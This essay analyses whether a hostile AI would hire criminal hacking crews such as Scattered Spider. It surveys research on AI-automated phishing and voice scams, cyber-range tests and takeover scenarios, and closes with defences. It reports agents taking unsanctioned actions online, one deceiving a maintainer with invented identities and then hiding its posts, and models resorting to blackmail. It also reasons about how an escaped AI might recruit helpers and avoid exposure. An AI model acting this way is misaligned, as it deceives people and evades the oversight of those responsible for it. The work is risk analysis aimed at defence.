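Phishing works better when the message is tailored to its reader, but researching each reader used to take a person some time. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automated this research in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants. Their software took an email address, searched the web for information about its owner and wrote a message to match. These messages had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing. This result doesn't show whether a human researcher would have done better.

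*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts, using 101 people in four groups. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent for messages by human experts, the same for fully automated messages, and 56 per cent for AI with some human help. The AI's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88 per cent of cases. With about 25 people in each group, a single click moves the rate by four points, so the result shows only rough parity. The trial used models from 2024, which current models have since overtaken.

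Hoxhunt, a firm that trains employees to spot phishing, has tested AI against human phishing experts since 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the AI was 31 per cent less effective than the humans at the start and 24 per cent more effective by March 2025. The firm profits from alarm about phishing, but the academic results are consistent with its findings. A 2023 IBM test, in which a human-written email narrowly beat an AI-written one, is now out of date.

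The success rate of AI-written phishing emails varies with the audience and with how success is defined. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent such emails to 108 older volunteers and compromised 11 per cent of them. Although any one target is unlikely to be fooled, that rate is profitable for a sender with thousands of addresses.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI had written from people's public social media posts. Participants rated them more realistic than the phishing examples in the comparison group, and were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal.

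None of these experiments covered the research that Scattered Spider does before a call. But software that can profile thousands of strangers from their email addresses could probably profile a company's IT staff too.

### Speaking on the phone

A phone call is harder to automate than an email because the other person may ask something unexpected. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) presented an early bot, built from commercial speech and language services, that could hold a whole scam call with a volunteer.

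Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) have since run a much larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, in which they surveyed 4,100 people and interviewed another 12. Across three scam scenarios and five AI models, AI callers did about as well as human scammers. Listeners correctly identified AI callers about 70 per cent of the time, but they recognised human callers as human in only 24 to 46 per cent of cases, so much of their apparent skill at spotting AI was probably suspicion of everyone. People answering a survey have less at stake than a help-desk agent with a procedure to follow, so these figures don't show how often an AI would obtain a password reset.

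Criminals already use AI callers on the public. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes a criminal service whose voice agents pose as Apple Support and ask people whose devices have been stolen for their passcodes and login codes. Ticong's *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code on 100K+ Numbers in Vishing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security firm Rapid7 found a scammer who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a phishing and calling operation with more than 100,000 phone numbers. The operation targeted people who held cryptocurrency, the same kind of victim that Tyler Buchanan's group robbed.

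Companies report such calls too. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41 per cent of security chiefs said that AI deepfakes had been used against their organisations in the past year (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). If listeners so often mistake humans for machines, some of those reports are probably wrong.

Human callers are still active. In 2026 a hacker stole the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido after phoning a customer support agent. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, quotes the security researcher Troy Hunt as saying "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." The Dutch police have released the caller's real voice, hoping someone will recognise it.

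The crews use both AI and human callers. Büyükkaya found that ShinyHunters affiliates automated some of their calls with two commercial AI voice services, Vapi and Bland. Yet in February 2026 Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters (SLH) was still offering women up to $1,000 a call. A security firm quoted by The Hacker News (2026) described an "SLH Operations Centre" that hands scripted calls, and even harassment, to paid contractors. If AI callers had been as good against help desks, a crew that already had them would have had little reason to pay people. But the crew may also have paid people out of habit, or because it feared the voice services would close its accounts. The advertisement is also ten months old, which is a long time for this technology.

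### Moving through a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates a research company with strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to take control of the research division's systems without being told how.

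GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168. For comparison, the attackers at MGM took about three days from entry to encryption by ALPHV's account, though they faced real staff.

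A major limit of the test was that the simulated network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and cut off access, as the staff of MGM and Transport for London eventually did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services and no real users, so the test did not cover Scattered Spider's usual way in, which is to deceive an employee or a help desk.

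*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on evading detection, a weakness that alert defenders could exploit. Its predecessor scored almost the same on evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI's later result with the same model suggests either that the two testers define "hardened" differently or that the result depended on the absence of a security team.

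OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A member of the public can't simply order such an attack. OpenAI reported that in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals protect against misuse by users, but they would offer less protection against a model that had itself decided to attack.

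Anyone can also download a slightly weaker model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model with freely available weights matched Anthropic's strongest model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July AISI had estimated that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

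The closed models are also improving faster than before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the tasks that models can complete unaided. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

AI agents have attacked real targets without being told to. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems while testing agents on a security challenge. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agents chose and carried out 19 such actions in total, without hiring anybody. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Nothing in its account suggests that the agents had aims of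 their own beyond the challenge, so they were not hostile AIs as defined here.

### Negotiating and laundering

AI has already written ransom demands. In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to automate nearly every part of a series of thefts. The model analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to set the ransom amounts, then wrote alarming ransom notes, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). This case doesn't show how well the model would have negotiated with a company's lawyers over several weeks.

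A hostile AI wouldn't have to be very good at extortion to match the crews. Unit 221B argues that their death threats make lawyers more likely to refuse payment. An AI that stayed polite and gave consistent answers might do better, though it would have just as much trouble convincing anyone that it had deleted the stolen data.

The evidence on laundering is even thinner. Software can move cryptocurrency between wallets, but converting it to ordinary money usually means opening an account with a business that checks customers' identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that automated much of this. Its bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and passed identity checks. In a separate scheme, the operation lured real people into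 completing a genuine check, then took over the verified session.

Anthropic doesn't say that anyone laundered a ransom through these accounts. Laundering is hard for human criminals too. The FBI, for example, got most of one large transfer from the Caesars ransom frozen. A hostile AI might avoid part of the problem by paying helpers and suppliers in cryptocurrency and leaving them to convert it to ordinary money.

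### How the crews use AI

The best evidence on crews linked to the Com comes from the same Anthropic report. It describes several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used Claude to steal data. One group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The group also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

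These thefts were from real companies, in the kind of cloud systems that AISI's simulated network lacked. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Most of the intrusions began with stolen credentials, but the affiliates also used phone calls and phishing to get employees to let them in. They saved money on AI by stealing victims' access keys, and used one victim's account to run further attacks for about three weeks.

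Anthropic only suspects the link to ShinyHunters, and at least one of the operators spoke French, so the report shows less about Scattered Spider's English-speaking callers. The report covers only people Anthropic caught using its products, and it presents the most notable cases. But none of the affiliates had used Anthropic's strongest models, so the cases probably understate what a crew with better access could do.

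Anthropic concludes that the skill of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. Operators often give the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, without understanding the victim's systems themselves. Anthropic's earlier analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse found that the most dangerous users stood out by how well they organised AI agents to carry out a series of steps, and no longer by technical skill.

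Two other cases from the autumn of 2026 fit that description. A criminal's AI agents compromised thousands of logins in less than six hours, according to *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026). A gang called CyberCartel used Claude and xAI's Grok against more than 400 Latin American institutions, according to *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

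The evidence does not show that anyone can now do what Scattered Spider does. CyberScoop highlighted the Chinese undergraduates in Anthropic's report, but two of them were studying in a school of computing and one had interned at a security company. AI made stealing easier for the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate, who could run a fleet of cloud servers but left one server's address and several passwords exposed. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker.

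### The substitution argument

A hostile AI would have reason to hire a hacker only if that were cheaper or safer than doing the work itself. The better AI becomes at intrusion and speech, the fewer jobs will meet that condition. In a test of breaking into a simulated network, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about a third of the lowest fee that Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters offered for one call to a real help desk. These are different jobs, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The caller would also be a witness, and the AI would have to weigh that risk even if the caller worked for free.

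The argument that AI can do without these hackers is strongest for technical work. By December 2026, two models could do much of this work alone, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had already used weaker models for most of theirs. The argument is less certain for phone calls. AI matched human scammers in experiments, but crews were still paying human callers in early 2026.

A less capable AI would have more use for skilled people. It might have money but be unable to break into a well-defended network, and so hire someone who could. But it would probably also be worse at choosing a competent hacker, checking the work and keeping its story consistent over weeks of chat. There may therefore be only a short period, or none, when an AI can manage a crew but not replace it.

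But as AI voices improve, companies have more reason to stop accepting a phone call as proof of identity. Transport for London already made its staff reset their passwords in person after its breach. If in-person checks become normal, progress in AI speech will make people who can show up more valuable to attackers, because software can't pass those checks.

### What still takes a person

The clearest thing a hostile AI would still need is people who can go to a place in person. The Silent Ransom Group had practised callers and still advertised for people to walk into law firms. Scattered Spider doesn't obviously supply such people. Its convicted members worked through phones and computers, and several are now in prison. The violent part of the Com does have people who will go to an address, but mostly to attack it, which is a different job from entering an office unnoticed.

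An AI also has no legal identity it could use to rent a building, register a company or take delivery of equipment. Christina Chapman provided North Korea's workers with a home address for about three years. Many Com members are minors, who can't easily sign a lease or run a company, and the adults with convictions would be poor choices to name on the paperwork. The crews do trade in other people's identities, such as stolen personal records and hijacked police email accounts. These may be enough to complete an online form, but a person still has to sign for a parcel.

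The operation that Anthropic described got past identity checks that require showing a face, through automation or with the unknowing help of a real person. An AI wouldn't always need to hire anyone to pass these checks, but it would still need someone for checks done in person.

An insider has a real job, a pass and colleagues who trust them, and no outsider can imitate all of that for long. The crews aren't insiders, but they know how to look for them. Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters offered employees a share of the ransom, and SIM swappers have bribed phone company staff. An AI could post the same offers without the crews' help. A well-known criminal name might make an employee more confident of being paid, but this advantage is probably small because so many impostors have used the ShinyHunters name.

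The crews would be most useful to a hostile AI as someone to blame, but it could get most of that benefit without paying anyone, by copying their methods and claiming the attack in their name, as the ShinyHunters impostors did. The crews boast and claim attacks that nobody can tie to them, and investigators expect a deceptive phone call followed by a data theft to be the work of young criminals. If investigators can no longer identify an attacker by skill, an AI's intrusion could pass for one of the crews'. Hiring a real member would give the police someone to arrest, who might then show them the AI's messages.

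## Are they the most useful helpers a hostile AI could find?

Writers who describe an AI taking power usually give it human helpers. These are more often people who can sign a lease, or who already work somewhere the AI is trying to reach, and seldom hired criminals.

### Who helps the AI in published scenarios

Cold Takes' 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a huge population of AIs, each about as able as a person, working together against humanity. People could switch off the servers the AIs run on, so the AIs recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not realise what it was for.

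Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, threats and promises of better treatment later as ways a hostile AI could win human allies. He also mentions a deal with a government. His list doesn't include paying criminals, and most of the tasks he thinks an AI would want allies for require a legal identity more than any skill.

Criminals do appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. SuperSummary's study guide describes the book's fictional AI, Sable, giving sophisticated tools to criminal organisations. Sable's other helpers include bribed researchers, people who front its social media accounts, and an intermediary through whom it keeps robots in a remote barn. Using corporate spies is one of several ways it might steal a copy of itself. It gets money through fraud, theft and remote freelance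 work, for which it uses a fake face on video.

If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that this part of the story is deliberately slow and easy to follow, to show how many options an escaped AI would have. The list of helpers is therefore an illustration and not a forecast.

*AI 2027* (2025), another fictional scenario, puts more weight on governments. In its August 2027 chapter, American intelligence agencies worry most that an AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Earlier in the story, safety researchers test an AI by staging an offer from a supposed AI-rights activist who wants to free it. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a paper for Britain's AI summit that raises the possibility of terrorists or AI sympathisers giving a system the goal of preserving itself. In that case,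 the AI wouldn't have to recruit anyone.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) comes closest to describing a hostile AI that hires a crew. It considers AI agents that plan a crime and hire people for parts of it through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The people hired may not know they are taking part in a crime. Each of the paper's three scenarios starts with a human user, though in one of them the user asked for something legal and the agent went further.

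None of these writers set out to compare possible recruits, so it proves little that they hardly mention hackers. But several of them independently named property, protection and access to laboratories as things an AI would lack, and Scattered Spider doesn't sell any of these.

### The case for the crews

The argument that the crews would be the best helpers needs five premises:

1. A hostile AI would need human help for a time.
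2. Part of that help would be getting past people and organisations.
3. The crews sell this without asking who pays.
4. No other group does it better.
5. The risks of using them are bearable.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long the first premise will hold. They discuss when AI could keep its own power stations, mines and chip factories running if everyone died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years.

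Cotra and Lee also considered a halfway stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Cotra thought that a few thousand people might be enough if robots did the rest. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because people have to be on site when machines break, for example at a mine in Chile. He also doubted that people would put up with it.

Either way, the premise seems likely to hold for some years. But the work they describe is mining, logging and climbing telephone poles. Most people who do such jobs would keep working for their ordinary employers, so a hostile AI could depend on millions of workers while recruiting very few of them.

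One objection is that a hostile AI could get more help by running more AI systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize power, describes a scenario in which a leading project runs millions of superintelligent systems at once. A crude form of AI recruiting AI already exists. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models and hijacks them for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. More AI systems would let a hostile AI do more thinking and computer work, but it would still need some people for physical tasks and tasks that require a legal identity.

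### Getting past people

The second premise depends on the AI starting outside the organisations it wants to enter, but it may start inside. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that misaligned agents, those with aims their developers didn't intend, would hold a privileged insider position at the companies that build them. They could use it to influence the training of their successors. An agent that already has a working login doesn't need hackers to get one by phoning the help desk.

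A hostile AI used inside its developer's own offices would still have to deal with the people who work there. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) examines how such an AI might sway employees' decisions, for example by building trust over many conversations and learning what each of them cares about. It might also threaten them. In simulations Anthropic ran on 16 models from several developers, some models resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals seemed to require it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The scenarios were artificial and the models are now old, but the results show that an AI might go after an insider directly, without paying a crew to impersonate one.

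The best evidence that people are a real obstacle comes from the British testing incident of July 2026. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and a suspicious member of the public examined the code in an isolated environment.

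A practised human deceiver might have done better, which counts in favour of the premise. But the agent did the deceiving itself and didn't look for a person to do it. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, wrote that the incident differed from earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic because the agent deceived without being told to. AISI doesn't know how far the agent believed it was still in a fictional test. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

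### Selling without asking

The third premise is about half true. Sellers of SIM swaps and forged police requests worked for strangers, and hired callers seem willing to do so too. But crews that break into large companies mostly choose their own victims.

The crews have one modest advantage as employees of an AI. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire somebody. A worker cheated by an AI may therefore have nobody to sue, but a hacker selling an illegal service never expected to sue anyone. All criminals share this advantage, however, and the lack of legal recourse doesn't seem to deter law-abiding people much either.

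RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can book people for errands, claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Offers included $100 for holding up a sign and $5 for photographs. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* put the ratio at about one client for every 1,000 workers. Gizmodo also doubted that agents were posting the tasks on their own initiative, and noted that the sign-holding job was a contest that paid only three winners. The sign-ups are therefore better evidence of a supply of willing people than of demand from AI. Many people don't mind who is paying them, so a hostile AI wouldn't have to go to criminals to find such workers.

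### The alternatives

The fourth premise needs a comparison with other groups. In the table below, J marks a judgement. Unmarked entries rest on particular cases or advertised prices, sometimes only one or two.

| Group | Skill | Willingness | Price | Secrecy | Reliability | Physical reach | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Com crews | High at deceiving help desks, uneven elsewhere | Callers advertise for hire; break-in crews prefer their own targets | $500 to $1,000 offered per call; far more for a full intrusion (J) | Poor: boasting and feuds | Good for some SIM swaps, otherwise unproven | Mostly threats and assaults | 17 and 33 months to arrest in the two clearest cases |
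| Insiders at AI and cloud companies | Already have access (J) | Rare (J) | High, unless deceived or threatened (J) | Good at first, but employers keep logs (J) | Good for a single act (J) | Inside the building (J) | Short once an investigation starts (J) |
| Professional ransomware gangs | High (J) | Rent out tools; seldom attack for a fee (J) | 20 per cent of a ransom for tools and support | Better than the crews (J), though one gang's chats leaked | Mixed: ALPHV cheated an affiliate | Weak: one gang found a tenth of its recruits usable | Years, where police can't reach them (J) |
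| Gig workers who suspect nothing | Ordinary errands | High if the task looks lawful (J) | $5 to $100 in early listings | Know little, but have no reason to hide it (J) | Fair for simple tasks (J) | Wide (J) | Long if the work is lawful (J) |
| States | Very high (J) | Only for their own advantage (J) | Technology or control, more than money (J) | Strong (J) | Lasts while interests agree (J) | Very wide (J) | Indefinite (J) |
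| People who want humanity harmed | Usually low (J) | High (J) | Low (J) | Poor if they want an audience (J) | Committed but hard to direct (J) | Wherever they live (J) | Unknown (J) |

An insider at an AI or cloud company already has the access a caller would be trying to get. A successful caller gets one employee's login for a short time, while a willing engineer may have access for years and know which requests look normal. Willing engineers would be hard to find, because most employees would presumably report being approached, and each report would warn the company. In *AI 2027*, a spy at the fictional laboratory gets through a round of security checks and keeps passing secrets to Beijing until the US government wiretaps the staff. An insider like that, though, would already be working for someone other than the AI.

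Ransomware gangs overlap with the crews more than the other groups do. Their members are older and have more experience of running a business, and the Russian ones are hard to arrest. But most of the gangs lack native English speakers who can pass for an American employee on the phone, which is why ALPHV found Scattered Spider useful. The crews are probably the best people to hire for those calls.

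States can offer a hostile AI things that no gang has, such as guarded buildings with their own electricity. But a government that sheltered an AI would want to control it and would be far better able to do so than young hackers, so the arrangement might benefit the government more than the AI.

Some people in the Com may already want humanity harmed, but court records show little sign of them among the members who hack companies. A hostile AI recruiting there would mostly not find both skill and that conviction in the same person.

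The fourth premise therefore holds for a narrow service, impersonating an employee in fluent English. It fails for nearly everything else in the table.

### Whether the risks are bearable

The crews feud and attract police attention, so exposure is likely eventually, though probably not before a short job is over. Extortion gangs routinely accept this risk.

A gang can withstand arrests better than a hostile AI could. ShinyHunters lost members in several rounds of arrests, and the name came back each time. If investigators worked out that one of a hacker's clients was an AI acting on its own, they would have reason to look for every server it used, and AI companies would have reason to help them.

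Karnofsky's essay gives some reason to doubt that exposure would be so damaging. He expects warning signs before a takeover but isn't confident that people would stop it in time, and he compares the situation to civil wars, which can move quickly from calm to fighting. If he is right, an AI that was nearly ready to act might tolerate a careless helper. But most of the published scenarios involve a long period of quiet, and an AI that needed years of it could not tolerate such a helper.

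Krook identifies a legal difference that also affects secrecy. Under the "innocent agent" principle, someone who doesn't know that a task is part of a crime is not guilty of it. A gig worker who grows suspicious can therefore go to the police at little personal risk. A hacker who has just broken into a company would risk prosecution by doing so, which makes the hacker safer for the client until an arrest. After that, the hacker is the greater risk, because informing on the client could bring a lighter sentence.

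### An AI with the abilities of 2024

Suppose an AI no better than the leading models of 2024 had escaped from its developer with some money. It could have written a convincing phishing email and gotten through a simple scam call, but it could not have taken over even a weakly defended company's network. Hired hackers would have helped this AI more than they would help any later one.

It would also have made a poor client, as would the newer model that hallucinated a colleague while running Anthropic's shop. A crew could probably have fooled an AI like that by lying about what it had stolen, and might have found out that its client was an AI by asking awkward questions.

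A hostile AI would have gained most from somebody who knew what it was and covered for its mistakes. The ideal helper would have been an engineer at an AI company who sympathised with it, if such a person existed. Crews like Scattered Spider would have been the next most useful, because they could at least get it into places it couldn't reach on its own. Ransomware gangs would have been less interested in a small and erratic customer. A government would have had no reason to bargain with a 2024 model when it could run one itself.

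### An AI with the abilities of late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest public model could do much of the technical work of an intrusion alone. Criminals with weaker tools are also succeeding. *This Hacker Let His Rogue AI Program Do All the Work* (Charles, 2026) reports that a Chinese hacker used autonomous agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies with little effort.

Current AI has weaknesses that a human partner might make up for. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found AI agents significantly weaker on tasks that need strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of what an opponent will do. Models have had only modest scores for evading detection in the half year since, which suggests that stealth is still a problem. The crews are quick and persuasive on the phone, but they aren't known for stealth and are unlikely to provide it, since they film their own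 intrusions.

This AI would mainly lack physical presence and a legal identity. Tasks on RentAHuman have included collecting a package from a post office, which an AI can't do by hacking. The ranking below is based entirely on judgement, with 1 as the most useful.

| Group | AI of 2024 | AI of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders at AI and cloud companies | 1 | 2 |
| Com crews | 2 | 5 |
| Professional ransomware gangs | 3 | 6 |
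| Gig workers who suspect nothing | 4 | 1 |
| People who want humanity harmed | 5 | 4 |
| States | 6 | 3 |

I would not defend every place in that table, and it averages over many possible aims.

The middle rankings are little better than guesses, and the order would change if the AI had a different aim. The crews stay above the ransomware gangs because an AI that wanted to get past one stubborn help desk might still pay someone to call it. States move up if the AI is much stronger, because it might then have something a government wanted.

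### Mercenaries and believers

Nobody has seen a criminal find out that a client was a hostile AI, so we can only guess from motives how one would react. A hacker who works for money would have no immediate reason to quit, since the payment would be worth the same. To quit on principle, he would have to believe that the client really was an AI and that its plans threatened him too. Many people in these chats would think the claim that a client was an AI was a joke.

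But the discovery would make his secret more valuable. If he hacks partly to impress his friends, he would now have a better story than they do. If the police arrest him, he could offer prosecutors something more valuable than an accomplice's name. The AI could pay him more to keep quiet, but he could take the money and talk anyway. Some mercenaries would probably stay, but the AI would have no good way to tell which ones would.

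The AIs Karnofsky describes could promise to treat their allies well after a takeover. That might persuade someone who expected the AIs to win and keep their word, but it is a weak offer to a hired caller who may not trust a client to pay even within the week.

Believers would be steadier in some ways, and Russia's politically committed saboteurs took on more ambitious attacks than its other saboteurs did. Krook describes a man who acted on a chatbot's encouragement without being paid. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told his AI companion he meant to kill the Queen. It answered approvingly and told him he could do it. Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he had gone there.

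Chail knew he was talking to software, and that didn't put him off. But he came up with the plan himself, the chatbot had no aims, and he failed. The case suggests that an AI could find people willing to act for it, but that they may be unwell and hard to direct.

Wanting to free an AI is also different from wanting people dead. An activist who thought an AI deserved rights might abandon it on learning that it meant to harm people, so a hostile AI would have to deceive such sympathisers. Only those who wanted people dead could know its full plans and stay, and presumably far fewer of them have useful skills.

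If the helper never learns who the client is, none of this matters much. But then the crews' lack of scruples also matters less, because an errand that looks harmless doesn't require an unscrupulous person.

### Defences that work whoever is paying

A help desk can't tell whether a caller works for a gang, a government or an AI, but hardware keys and limits on resetting administrator accounts work equally well against all three. Voice and video checks are less reliable. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) claims that AI can already defeat both. ThreatDown sells security products, so it has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible enough to justify requiring administrators to appear in person.

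Companies can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, such as copying an AI model out of its developer's systems. This protects against an employee who has been bribed, blackmailed or slowly persuaded by an AI. It also protects against an AI agent that already has a login, provided that the second approval comes from a person. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code in July 2026, but AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on vigilance. Software should block these actions until both approvals are given, so that one tired reviewer isn't the only barrier.

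Companies can also watch their own AI agents as closely as they watch staff with similar access. The unsanctioned activity in the British tests ran from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring detected it. AISI has since begun building real-time monitoring for each test, and now requires a reason before it gives an agent internet access.

Legal reform could make human helpers more careful. Krook proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. He would also make AI developers liable for some public harms. Punishing someone who collected a parcel in good faith seems harsh, and penalties for people wouldn't deter the AI itself. Platforms are a better place to start. If they had to verify the person or company responsible for every agent that hires people, police could trace human criminals more easily,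 and an AI acting on its own would need a stolen or borrowed identity.

Helpers need a safe way to report a suspicious client. A hacker who fears prosecution has little reason to come forward before an arrest, when the information would be most useful. Prosecutors could offer leniency for early reports about any anonymous client, without first determining whether the client was human.
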